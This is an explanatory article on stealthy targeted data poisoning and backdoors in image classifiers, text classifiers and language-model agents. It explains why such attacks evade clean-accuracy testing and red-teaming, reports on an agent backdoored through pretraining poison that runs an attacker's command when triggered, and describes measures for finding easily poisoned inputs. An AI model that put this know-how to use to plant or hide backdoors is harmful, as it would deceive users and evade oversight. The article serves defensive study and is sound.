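# Stealthy targeted poisoning of deep learning models and why it is hard to detect

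## What targeted poisoning is and how its success is measured

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine-learning model's training examples to change how the model behaves. Targeted poisoning makes the model misbehave on a few chosen inputs while it works normally on everything else. An attacker might want a face-recognition system to mistake one particular person for someone else, or a spam filter to let one sender's mail through, while the system otherwise works well enough that nobody has a reason to inspect it. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers, text classifiers and, more recently, large language models.

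### Training a model, and attacking the training

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes a picture as input and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". To train it, the developer collects pictures with their correct labels and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers on this training data are from the correct ones. The developer then checks the model on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so an attacker with control of 1% of the training data controls 500 images.

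A poisoning attack interferes with a model's training. An evasion attack leaves training alone and alters an input when the model is used, for example by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), likewise separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. The difference matters most when the attacker cannot alter the input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's mail. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can send mail of their own that may end up in the filter's training data.

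Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some influence over the training process. Vassilev and colleagues list three: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than a day of contact with users; mass mailings intended to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. Tay's failure was public and obvious. The VirusTotal case is closer to targeted poisoning because it involved a single family of malware.

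### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to make a model worse at everything. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls this an availability attack and uses "integrity attack" for poisoning that implants a particular behaviour. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran one attack of each type on the same models. They trained three small classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, first with clean data and then with 20% of it poisoned. The indiscriminate attack gave the poisoned images random wrong labels. The targeted attack taught the model to give one fixed answer whenever a certain mark appeared in the image. All figures below are percentages, and accuracy is measured on untampered test images.

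| Model | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, random wrong labels | Accuracy, targeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| Random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100.00 |

The wrong labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by seven points. The targeted attack lowered it by only a quarter of a point but worked almost every time. Neither lowered the random forest's accuracy much, so indiscriminate poisoning is not always easy to notice. None of the three models is a deep network, but deep networks had shown the same combination of near-normal accuracy and a reliable hidden fault nine years earlier.

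That earlier work concerned backdoors. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, meaning a pattern, phrase or condition that activates the rule. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a road-sign classifier that read stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit when one carried a particular sticker. A backdoor attacker needs access to the system during training and again during use, to add the trigger to the input. A triggerless attack requires access only to the training. It changes the model's answer on one specific, unmodified input chosen beforehand, such as a given photograph of a given person. This makes it narrower than a backdoor, which can work on any input to which the attacker adds the trigger.

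Researchers define "targeted" differently. Vassilev and colleagues use it only for triggerless attacks and classify backdoors separately, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Gu and colleagues use it for attacks in which the adversary chooses a specific wrong answer rather than accepting any wrong answer. For detection, the most useful definition is the broad one that covers both backdoors and triggerless attacks, because both preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

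Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, every label stays correct and the attacker alters the pictures too slightly for a person to notice, so someone checking the dataset by eye would see, for example, a frog labelled "frog". Shafahi and colleagues point out that the attacker then does not need inside access, and could leave such images on the web for a data-collecting program to pick up. Malware classifiers are similarly exposed. Anyone can submit a file to a scanning service, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and antivirus software then labels it.

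Backdoors can be clean-label or dirty-label, and clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples. Researchers study triggerless attacks mostly with clean labels, because these attacks would be easy if the attacker could also choose the labels.

Some attackers can compromise a model without tampering with the victim's training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "data poisoning" only for cases where the victim trains the model on tampered data using their own procedure. It uses "model poisoning" for cases where the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) described how tampered weights in a downloaded language model can expose a backdoor after the user fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on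 their own data. It proposed checking that weights are genuine, as is done for other software. Federated learning, in which a server combines updates that many participants compute on private data, gives attackers a related opening. Someone who downloads a tampered model can inspect only its weights, because they have no poisoned examples to search.

### The aim in symbols

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, give a compact statement of the triggerless attacker's aim. With their condition that all other predictions stay intact written out as a second line, it reads:

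f(x_t; w_p) = y_p

f(x; w_p) = f(x; w_c) for every other input x

Here f is the model, a function that takes an input and returns a label, and the semicolon separates the input from the weights. The attacker wants the model to give one input, the target x_t, the label y_p instead of its true label y_t. The weights w_c are those that training on clean data would have produced, and w_p are those produced by training on the poisoned set. In this formula, the attacker influences w_p only by supplying poisoned examples, which the developer then trains on. The attacker does not alter x_t, whereas an evasion attack does alter the input.

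The first line requires more than a wrong answer. If the attacker wants the model to classify a picture of a plane as "ship" and it outputs "bird", the attack has failed. The second line is an ideal, because even two training runs on unpoisoned data disagree on some inputs if they start from different random weights. In experiments, researchers therefore require only that overall accuracy barely change. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier of dogs and fish 1,099 times, each time with a different target image, and its accuracy of 99.5% fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most.

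For a backdoor, the first line has to cover a whole set of inputs. Gu and colleagues write P(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and P(x) = 0 if it does not. Wherever P(x) = 1, the backdoored model returns l(x), the attacker's label for that input, and an honestly trained model would have returned something else. They replace exact agreement on all remaining inputs with a test that a customer could run. The customer rejects the model if its accuracy on the customer's own held-out examples is below a threshold a*.

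### Measuring an attack and a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that a model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. What counts as an attempt depends on the attack. A backdoor's success rate can be measured on one poisoned model. Khan and Abusager added the trigger to test images and counted how many received the attacker's label, leaving out images that already belonged to that class. A triggerless attack on one target either succeeds or fails on each trained model, so measuring its success rate requires training repeatedly. Xu and colleagues trained eight models from different random starts for each pairing of a target image with the label an attacker wanted. A 99% success rate is a share of inputs for a backdoor but a share of training runs for a triggerless attack, so the two figures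 are not comparable.

Success rates also need a baseline, which is how often a clean model already gives the answer the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 pairings they considered because the clean model already gave that answer. Any study that leaves such pairings in overstates the attack's success. Half of the images Xu and colleagues used were ones that clean models often got wrong, so a random selection would probably contain fewer of these pairings.

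Text generators have no single correct label, so the measures need adapting. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German. It defined clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free outputs in which the model did not switch, and attack success rate as the share of triggered outputs in which it did. It also added near-trigger accuracy, the share of cases in which the model did not switch when given a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. High near-trigger accuracy means the backdoor is precise, so a tester is less likely to set it off by accident.

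The poisoning budget is the amount of training data the attacker controls, expressed as a share or a count. Xu and colleagues use the share, ε = |D_p| / |D_tr|, where D_p is the set of poisoned examples, D_tr is the whole training set and the bars mean "number of items in". For the CIFAR-10 attacker this is 500 / 50,000, or 1%. Sosnin and colleagues use the count, a maximum number n of changed examples. The two measures are interchangeable when the dataset's size is fixed, but not when it grows. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they trained from scratch, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. A smaller poisoned share therefore does not imply that a larger model is safer.

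A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce many false positives. If a detector finds all 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images at a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 495 of the 49,500 clean ones, so about half of the images it removes are clean. With a budget of 50 poisoned images and the same detector, roughly nine in ten removed images would be clean. For detectors that judge whole models instead of training examples, the rate is the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

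A detector's capabilities depend on its access to the model. White-box access means being able to read a model's weights, while black-box access means only being able to send it inputs and see the outputs. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, applies these terms to both attackers and defenders. Its white-box setting also includes access to the training data and training procedure, so a user who has downloaded only the weights falls into its intermediate category, "gray-box". It is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers do so to test a system against the worst case.

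### History

Poisoning is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the early attacks were indiscriminate. In 2017 Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, whose road-sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. The same year Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang demonstrated a forerunner of the clean-label triggerless attack, with a success rate of 57%. Shafahi and colleagues gave clean-label attacks their name in 2018 and reached 100% on the same dog-versus-fish task. That setting favoured the attacker because only the last layer of the network was trained, and it had more weights than there were training images. When the whole network was trained, on a different task, success peaked at 60%. Attacks later spread to text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against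 LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews and reported about 95% success with a poisoning budget of 1%. By 2025 Souly and colleagues were poisoning the pretraining of language models with up to 13 billion weights. Research on text also adopted terms from image classification, sometimes with changed meanings. Fendley and colleagues found "stealthiness" used both for poison that is hard to detect and for a small poisoning budget.

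## What stealth means and why clean accuracy does not reveal an attack

An attack is stealthy only relative to an observer. A developer who checks test scores, a contractor who reads the training data and an engineer who has the weights may each miss an attack that is obvious to another. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ideal stealth, in which no relevant inspection could easily tell a backdoored system from a clean one, from the measurable "footprints" an attack leaves. Nobody can establish ideal stealth, because no finite list of tests covers every possible inspection. In practice a claim of stealth concerns a particular observer, and five observers matter for targeted poisoning.

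| Observer | What the observer examines | The attack is hidden if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tester | The model's answers on ordinary test inputs | Clean accuracy stays about the same |
| Data reader | Training examples and their labels | Poisoned examples look normal to a person |
| Analyst of internal representations | The numbers the network computes on its way to an answer | Poisoned inputs produce numbers similar to those of clean inputs |
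| Weight inspector | The trained weights | No small group of weights stands out |
| Federated server | Participants' updates, but not their data | The attacker's update resembles the honest ones |

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses "imperceptibility" to mean that an attack hardly changes performance on clean inputs. The term can mislead, because an attack can meet this condition with a trigger that anyone would notice.

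### Hidden from one observer, plain to another

A backdoor with a visible patch, introduced by Gu and colleagues in 2017, can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. When Tajalli and colleagues planted one in a CIFAR-10 classifier by poisoning 5% of the training images, clean accuracy was 94.5%, against 94.7% for a clean model, and the attack success rate was 100%. Someone testing only the model's performance would have had no reason to worry, though someone looking through the training images could have spotted the patch.

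Conversely, an attack can leave no trace in the training data but stand out inside the model. One attack in the same study alters a model's weights directly, so there are no poisoned examples to find. The CIFAR-10 model kept a clean accuracy of 94.3%, and the attack again worked every time. But on a measure of how strongly the network's channels (the parallel filters inside an image model) react to the trigger, this attack scored 413, compared with 2 to 15 for the attacks that worked through training data.

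Tajalli and colleagues ran ten attacks on four image datasets and compared the footprints of 76 backdoored models. They used rank correlation, which is +1 when two measures put the attacks in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Measures of how much the trigger changes the image agreed fairly well with each other, at +0.69 on average. These image measures hardly agreed with measures on internal representations (−0.09) and tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from measures on weights and channels (−0.28). No attack had the smallest footprint on all three kinds of measure.

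A small footprint can also mean that the attack failed. One attack on a dataset of larger photographs scored 59.2 on the channel measure when it succeeded 73.6% of the time. With a smaller poisoning budget, the score fell to 0.4 and the success rate to 1%, so there was almost no backdoor left to measure. Many of these measurements also require the trigger or the poisoned examples, which a researcher has but a defender usually does not. A large footprint is therefore evidence that there is something to find, but it doesn't show that a defender would find it.

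### The argument about clean accuracy

The performance tester is the most common of the five observers, because almost every developer measures accuracy before releasing a model. The argument that this test misses targeted poisoning has three premises.

1. Clean accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, so each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs.
2. A targeted attack changes the model's answers on the target, or on inputs with the trigger, and leaves the other answers alone.
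3. Such inputs almost never occur among ordinary test inputs.

It follows that the average barely moves. Let q be the share of ordinary inputs that the attack affects, a the model's accuracy on all the others, and b its accuracy on the affected ones. Then

clean accuracy = (1 − q)·a + q·b

If the attack leaves a unchanged, clean accuracy cannot fall by more than q, even if the model gets every affected input wrong. If q is one in a million, clean accuracy can fall by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

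The first premise is true by definition. The second describes what the attacker wants, and Khaddaj and colleagues include it in their definition of a successful backdoor. The attacker largely controls the third and has reason to make it true, because a trigger that appeared often in ordinary use would set off the backdoor by accident and expose it.

Real attacks do not always leave ordinary performance intact. On CIFAR-10, the 19 backdoored models that Tajalli and colleagues trained had clean accuracies between 93.4% and 95.0%, and some scored slightly better than the clean model. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, one attack lowered clean accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8%. A developer with a clean model for comparison would notice that drop, but a customer who had only downloaded the poisoned model might not, because they would not know that 73% was achievable. Clean accuracy can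 therefore expose a clumsy attack, but a high score is not evidence that a model is free of a more careful one.

### The numbers

Suppose a model gets 95% of 10,000 test inputs right. Another 10,000 inputs of the same kind would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers scored as right or wrong, where s is the accuracy and n the number of test inputs:

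standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n ) = √( 0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.0022

The standard error is 0.22 percentage points. A triggerless attack that flips one target in the test set of 10,000 inputs changes the score by 0.01 points, about a twentieth of the standard error. The tester would need about 4.75 million inputs to reduce the standard error to 0.01 points, and one flipped answer in a set that large would change the score by proportionally less. The example also favors the tester by assuming that the attacker's target is in the test set, when it may be a photograph the tester has never seen.

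A more careful tester could run a clean model on the same 10,000 inputs and compare the two models answer by answer. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they remove the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Even so, if one model is right and the other wrong on 1% of the inputs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 points, ten times the effect of the flipped target. Two clean training runs also disagree on some inputs, so a disagreement alone does not reveal an attack. A tester who looked at every error would find about 500 others alongside the attacker's target.

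For a backdoor, the question is whether the test ever includes the trigger. If one ordinary input in a million contains it, the chance that 10,000 independent inputs include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the tester would need roughly three million inputs.

The same reasoning limits what a perfect result can establish. Suppose the tester knows exactly which misbehaviour to look for and sees none in 10,000 trials. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A backdoor that fires on one input in a million is 300 times rarer than that. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a behaviour is much rarer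 than 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

A failure rate below 0.03% can still mean many failures in deployment, because language models handle so many inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million trigger would come up by chance about a thousand times daily. An attacker who knows the trigger can also supply it at any time, so its rarity in ordinary use makes the attack harder for testers to find but doesn't protect anyone from it.

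### Why one network can hold both behaviours

The second premise fails for a sufficiently constrained model, which cannot learn the attacker's rule without getting worse at its ordinary task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a model has enough capacity to learn both.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each input has 100 features, 40 of which are zero in every ordinary input. The weights on those 40 features never affect an ordinary answer, so they can take any value without changing clean accuracy. An attacker can set these weights with poisoned examples in which some of those features are not zero, and no test on ordinary inputs will reveal their values.

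Manoj and Blum generalise this into what they call memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning labels to the sets, some classifier available to the learner gives those labels and still classifies ordinary data correctly with probability 1. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor can succeed within their framework. If it is larger, training can produce what they describe as "two classifiers in one", which applies the correct rule to ordinary inputs and the attacker's rule to the rest. In the cases they analyse, the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the training set, which fits the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues later found in language models.

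They also give a case in which poisoning does affect a performance measure. If a linear classifier must separate the classes by a clear margin while keeping its weights small, and the trigger changes inputs only slightly, then enough poisoned examples make a perfect fit impossible, and the developer sees that the training loss never reaches zero. Their proofs cover two-class classification by a learner that minimises training error, so they explain the behaviour of deep networks only by analogy. But deep networks do have spare capacity. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites experiments in which image networks reached over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, after researchers had assigned all its labels at random.

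Spare capacity explains why a network can learn a handful of odd examples, but not why training would bother to. Feldman's answer is that accurate learning requires it. He defines how far a learning algorithm A memorises example i of a dataset S as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, trained on S without example i]

where h is the trained model, x_i the input and y_i its label. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because that example was in the training data.

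Real data have a long tail. The class "bird", for example, contains common species in common poses and many unusual combinations, each of which may appear once in the training set or not at all. A single unusual example might represent a group that makes up about 1/n of all data, where n is the size of the training set, in which case learning it improves accuracy on the whole group. It might also be an outlier that will never recur. An algorithm cannot tell which from one example, so to benefit from the useful rare examples it must also memorise the useless ones, including some with wrong labels when the rest of the data gives no evidence for a better label.

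Feldman considers an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of input, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the roughly 15% that was possible. Experiments with differentially private training, which strictly limits the influence of any single example, also found lower accuracy. In one study Feldman cites, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7% with such training and 92.8% without it.

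Feldman was writing about accuracy and privacy, so applying the theory to poisoning is an inference, though a short one. A few poisoned examples resemble one more rare group with its own label, and an algorithm that learns from rare groups will learn from them too. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear whether results of this type extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps models handle new combinations of rare features. If that is right, a developer who suppressed memorisation to keep out poison would lose some of that ability as well as accuracy on rare examples.

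### A poisoned agent with normal test scores

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the argument in language models. It examines whether an attacker who can only place text on the public web could plant a backdoor in an agent, meaning a language model that carries out actions, in this case by issuing commands to a computer. The attacker's goal was to make the agent run a chosen command whenever a trigger appeared.

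The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. Each model then went through post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, in three stages that used only clean data: fine-tuning on example tasks, training on human safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check. Any backdoor in the finished agent had therefore survived all three stages.

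Their main measure is Pass@32. For each of about 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger, they sampled 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. They reason that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1, the share of single answers that contain the command, is closer to the attack success rate used for image classifiers. The figures below are percentages for the finished agents, using the more effective of two triggers and the more effective of two forms of poison. The ranges cover three training runs.

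| Model size | Pass@32 | Range | Pass@1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 | 0.0–1.7 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 | 1.5–25.7 |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 | 37.2–61.8 |

Pass@32 makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any one attempt. The largest model ran the attacker's command about half the time. The middle-sized model's attempts succeeded 10.9% of the time on average. If every attempt had that same chance, at least one of 32 would succeed on about 97% of prompts. The actual figure was 51.9%, so success was concentrated in certain prompts and training runs.

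The attack's success also depended heavily on the trigger and the form of poison. With the other trigger, Pass@32 was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% for the three model sizes. With the weaker form of poison, the largest model reached only 3.2%, even on the better trigger. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable. With the more effective form of poison, the averages rise with size for both triggers, but the ranges for the two smaller models overlap, and nobody has run the experiment at production scale.

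The poisoned models' clean scores were close to those of the unpoisoned models throughout. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks and the unpoisoned ones 58.3%. The gap was less than a point at every model size. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the finished poisoned 4-billion-weight agents chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent. The standard error of one such score is nearly 3 points, so this difference is within sampling error.

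Ordinary prompts did not bring out the backdoor either. On the 300 requests, the attacker's command appeared in 0.0% of answers at every model size and post-training stage. On prompts that matched the attack tests but lacked the trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. Unpoisoned models never produced it, with or without the trigger, so the agents would not have issued the command without the poisoning.

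### Would red-teaming find it?

One objection is that careful developers do not rely on average scores alone. They also use red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming searches for the worst cases instead of sampling typical ones, so the arithmetic about random test inputs does not apply to it.

There are far too many possible inputs to test them all for a trigger. The models that Hu and colleagues trained have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which allows about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 110 years. There are about 8 × 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens, and testing those would take over two trillion years. A trigger may be longer still, or may be a condition instead of a fixed phrase. Images allow even more possibilities, and the number of possible CIFAR-10 pictures has about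 7,400 digits.

No competent red team would try every sequence. Search programs look for inputs that make the unwanted output slightly more likely, then build on them. The objection has some force here, because this approach does work for some rare behaviours. Wu and Hilton tested it on small language models, looking for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and guided search estimated those probabilities better than random sampling did. However, they point out that such methods fail when no input producing the behaviour can be found. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens for the rarest outputs, and the estimated probability collapses to zero. Both studies concerned rare outputs that arose naturally in models of at most four layers. A planted backdoor could be easier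 to find, because the model responds to it so strongly, or harder, because a precise backdoor gives no response to inputs that are merely close to the trigger, which leaves the search with no partial progress to build on.

Forecasting can estimate the risk of a failure without finding one. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model will misbehave if asked repeatedly. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to the riskiest one in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that risk rises smoothly from the bad queries to the worst. A backdoor can break both assumptions, because the attacker's queries contain a trigger that the test queries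 lack, and the risk may jump from almost nothing to 50% with no intermediate cases to extrapolate from.

The tester must also specify the unwanted result in advance, but someone looking for a backdoor may know neither the trigger nor what it does. Better algorithms do not remove this difficulty. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) improves on random sampling by spending more effort on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the unwanted result, but like the other methods, it requires the tester to specify that result first.

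Red-teamers do best when they can narrow down either the trigger or the behavior it causes. The attacker's command appeared without the trigger in 0.06% of answers, or about six in 10,000. A tester who knew to look for suspicious commands might catch these, provided the prompts were of the right kind. For agents in use, Hu and colleagues recommend a related approach, which is to check commands before they run. The agent must eventually issue a command whatever the trigger is, so the check does not require knowing the trigger. It can stop the harm without establishing that the model is poisoned.

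None of this helps much against a triggerless attack on a classifier. Such an attack makes the model mislabel one unmodified input, and a red team that found the error would have no reason to think it was more than an ordinary mistake. Worst-case search adds to the confusion because it also finds slightly altered images that a clean model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that defenders should instead work out beforehand which inputs an attacker could most easily make the model misclassify, and protect those.

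## Which inputs are easy to poison

A triggerless attack can work every time on one photograph and almost never on another of the same kind of object. Xu and colleagues measured this variation on the first 100 test images of planes in CIFAR-10. They tried to make the model give each image each of the nine wrong labels, running eight trials for each of the 900 image-label pairs with a poisoning budget of 1%. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the pairs and in less than 40% of the trials for 17.44% of them.

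The spread is too wide to be due to chance, so some targets are much easier to poison than others. If every pair had the same 78.94% chance of success, all eight trials would succeed for about 15% of pairs (0.7894⁸), and three or fewer would succeed for only about 1%.

### Why the average misleads

The attack worked 79% of the time on average, but most pairs in this experiment faced a higher risk than that, and a sizeable minority faced a much lower one. An attacker's chance of success therefore depends partly on how much choice they have. An attacker who would be satisfied with any of a thousand images can pick an easy one and do better than the average, but someone who needs one particular face misidentified cannot switch to an easier photograph.

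Xu and colleagues argue that averages exaggerate what attacks can do against difficult targets, and recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest ones. Those are the worst case for the attacker. A defender needs to know about the easiest targets instead, because they are the defender's worst case.

### Four measures of vulnerability

To rank inputs without attacking them, Xu and colleagues propose four measures. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of the time that a model classifies the input correctly while it trains on clean data. The defender trains the model M times from different random starts, for N epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and checks the model's answer after every epoch:

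EPA = number of correct predictions / (M × N)

For example, 100 training runs of 40 epochs give 4,000 predictions, and if 3,960 of them are correct, EPA is 0.99. An image that every run got wrong for the first ten epochs and right for the other 30 would have an EPA of only 0.75, even though all the finished models would classify it correctly. The hypothesis is that inputs with low EPA are easier to poison.

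The dominant prediction score (DPS) uses the same predictions but counts how many went to the most common label, whether or not that label is correct. It is useful when nobody knows the true label. However, an image the model consistently gets wrong scores as high as one it consistently gets right. This was rare among the 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the highest DPS, where the most common label was correct for 99.55% of images. It was correct for only about 46% of the 2,000 images with the lowest DPS.

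Neither score depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. Poisoning distance does. It is the smallest single step that changes a clean model's weights enough for the model to give the target the attacker's label:

δ = min{ η > 0 : f(x_t; w_c − η·g) = y_p }

As before, f is the model, w_c its clean weights, x_t the target and y_p the attacker's label. The gradient g gives the rate at which the loss would rise with each weight if y_p were the correct label, so a step against g makes y_p more likely. This step has size η and is a stand-in for an attack through the training data.

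The fourth measure is a lower bound on the poisoning budget:

τ = max{ ⟨w_p, g_c⟩ / k, 0 }

Here w_p is the weights after the step just described, g_c is the average gradient of the clean training data at those weights, the angle brackets denote a dot product, and k is a constant that depends only on the number of classes. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so the poisoned examples must offset the gradient of the clean ones. With a budget below τ, they cannot do so at w_p. A smaller attack might still succeed, however, because the model might also mislabel the target at other weights.

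| Measure | What the defender needs besides the input |
|---|---|
| Ergodic prediction accuracy | Its true label, clean training data and many training runs |
| Dominant prediction score | Clean training data and many training runs |
| Poisoning distance | The wrong label to guard against and a clean model's weights |
| Lower bound on the budget | The same, plus the clean training data |

The last two are much faster to compute. For one image and one clean CIFAR-10 model, the distances for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds to compute, and the budget bounds took about 30 seconds.

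### How well the measures separate easy from hard

In their largest test, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class. They ran eight attack trials on each image for each of the nine wrong labels, or 72,000 runs in total. For planes, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on low-EPA images and 47.28% on high-EPA ones. The attack also succeeded less often on high-EPA images in the other classes.

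In a second experiment, low-EPA images were easier to attack even though every clean run classified all the included images correctly at the end of training. The experiment used transfer learning, in which the developer keeps most of an already trained network fixed and trains only a new last layer. One attack succeeded in 94.7% of attempts against low-EPA images and 49.8% against high-EPA ones. A weaker attack succeeded in 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

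The final model's confidence doesn't always show which images are easy to poison, though it is a simpler measure. In a test that tried to get planes classified as birds, the clean model gave the true label an average confidence of 0.9985 on a high-EPA group and 0.9999 on a lower-EPA group. The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on the first group and 90.5% on the second. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose lower-EPA images with confidence above 0.98, so the result does not show that confidence is useless in general. It does show that the course of training can reveal a vulnerability that isn't visible in the final model's confidence.

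Comparing the two ends of a ranking makes any measure look good, and EPA predicted attack success much less well on ordinary images. For 200 randomly chosen images of planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.144 for the main attack, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in success, and −0.511 for another attack. The correlations for DPS were −0.095 and −0.390, and with 200 images, −0.095 could easily be chance. EPA can pick out extreme cases, but a small difference between two images' scores is weak evidence of which is safer.

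Poisoning distance and the budget bound give some indication of which wrong labels are easier to induce. For each class, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong label to induce with the hardest. Both measures ranked the two labels correctly for eight of the ten classes, and both were wrong for horses. The difference between the averages was small compared with the variation between images, so these measures are also better at describing groups than at predicting the result for a single image.

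### Easy in which setting?

EPA also predicted attack success on a second network architecture, VGG-13. When the attacker's target label was "bird", the main attack succeeded in 21.9% of runs on high-EPA images, 78.1% on medium-EPA images and 100% on low-EPA images. These figures are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each group had only four images, with eight trials per image.

The attacker's budget also matters. At a budget of 1%, the attack succeeded over 96% of the time on both high-EPA and low-EPA dog images. At 0.1%, it succeeded 66.2% of the time on low-EPA dogs and 26.3% of the time on high-EPA ones. In a separate test on ten very easy and ten very hard CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 0.1% produced 70% success on the easy images, while a budget fifty times larger (5%) produced only 72.5% on the hard ones.

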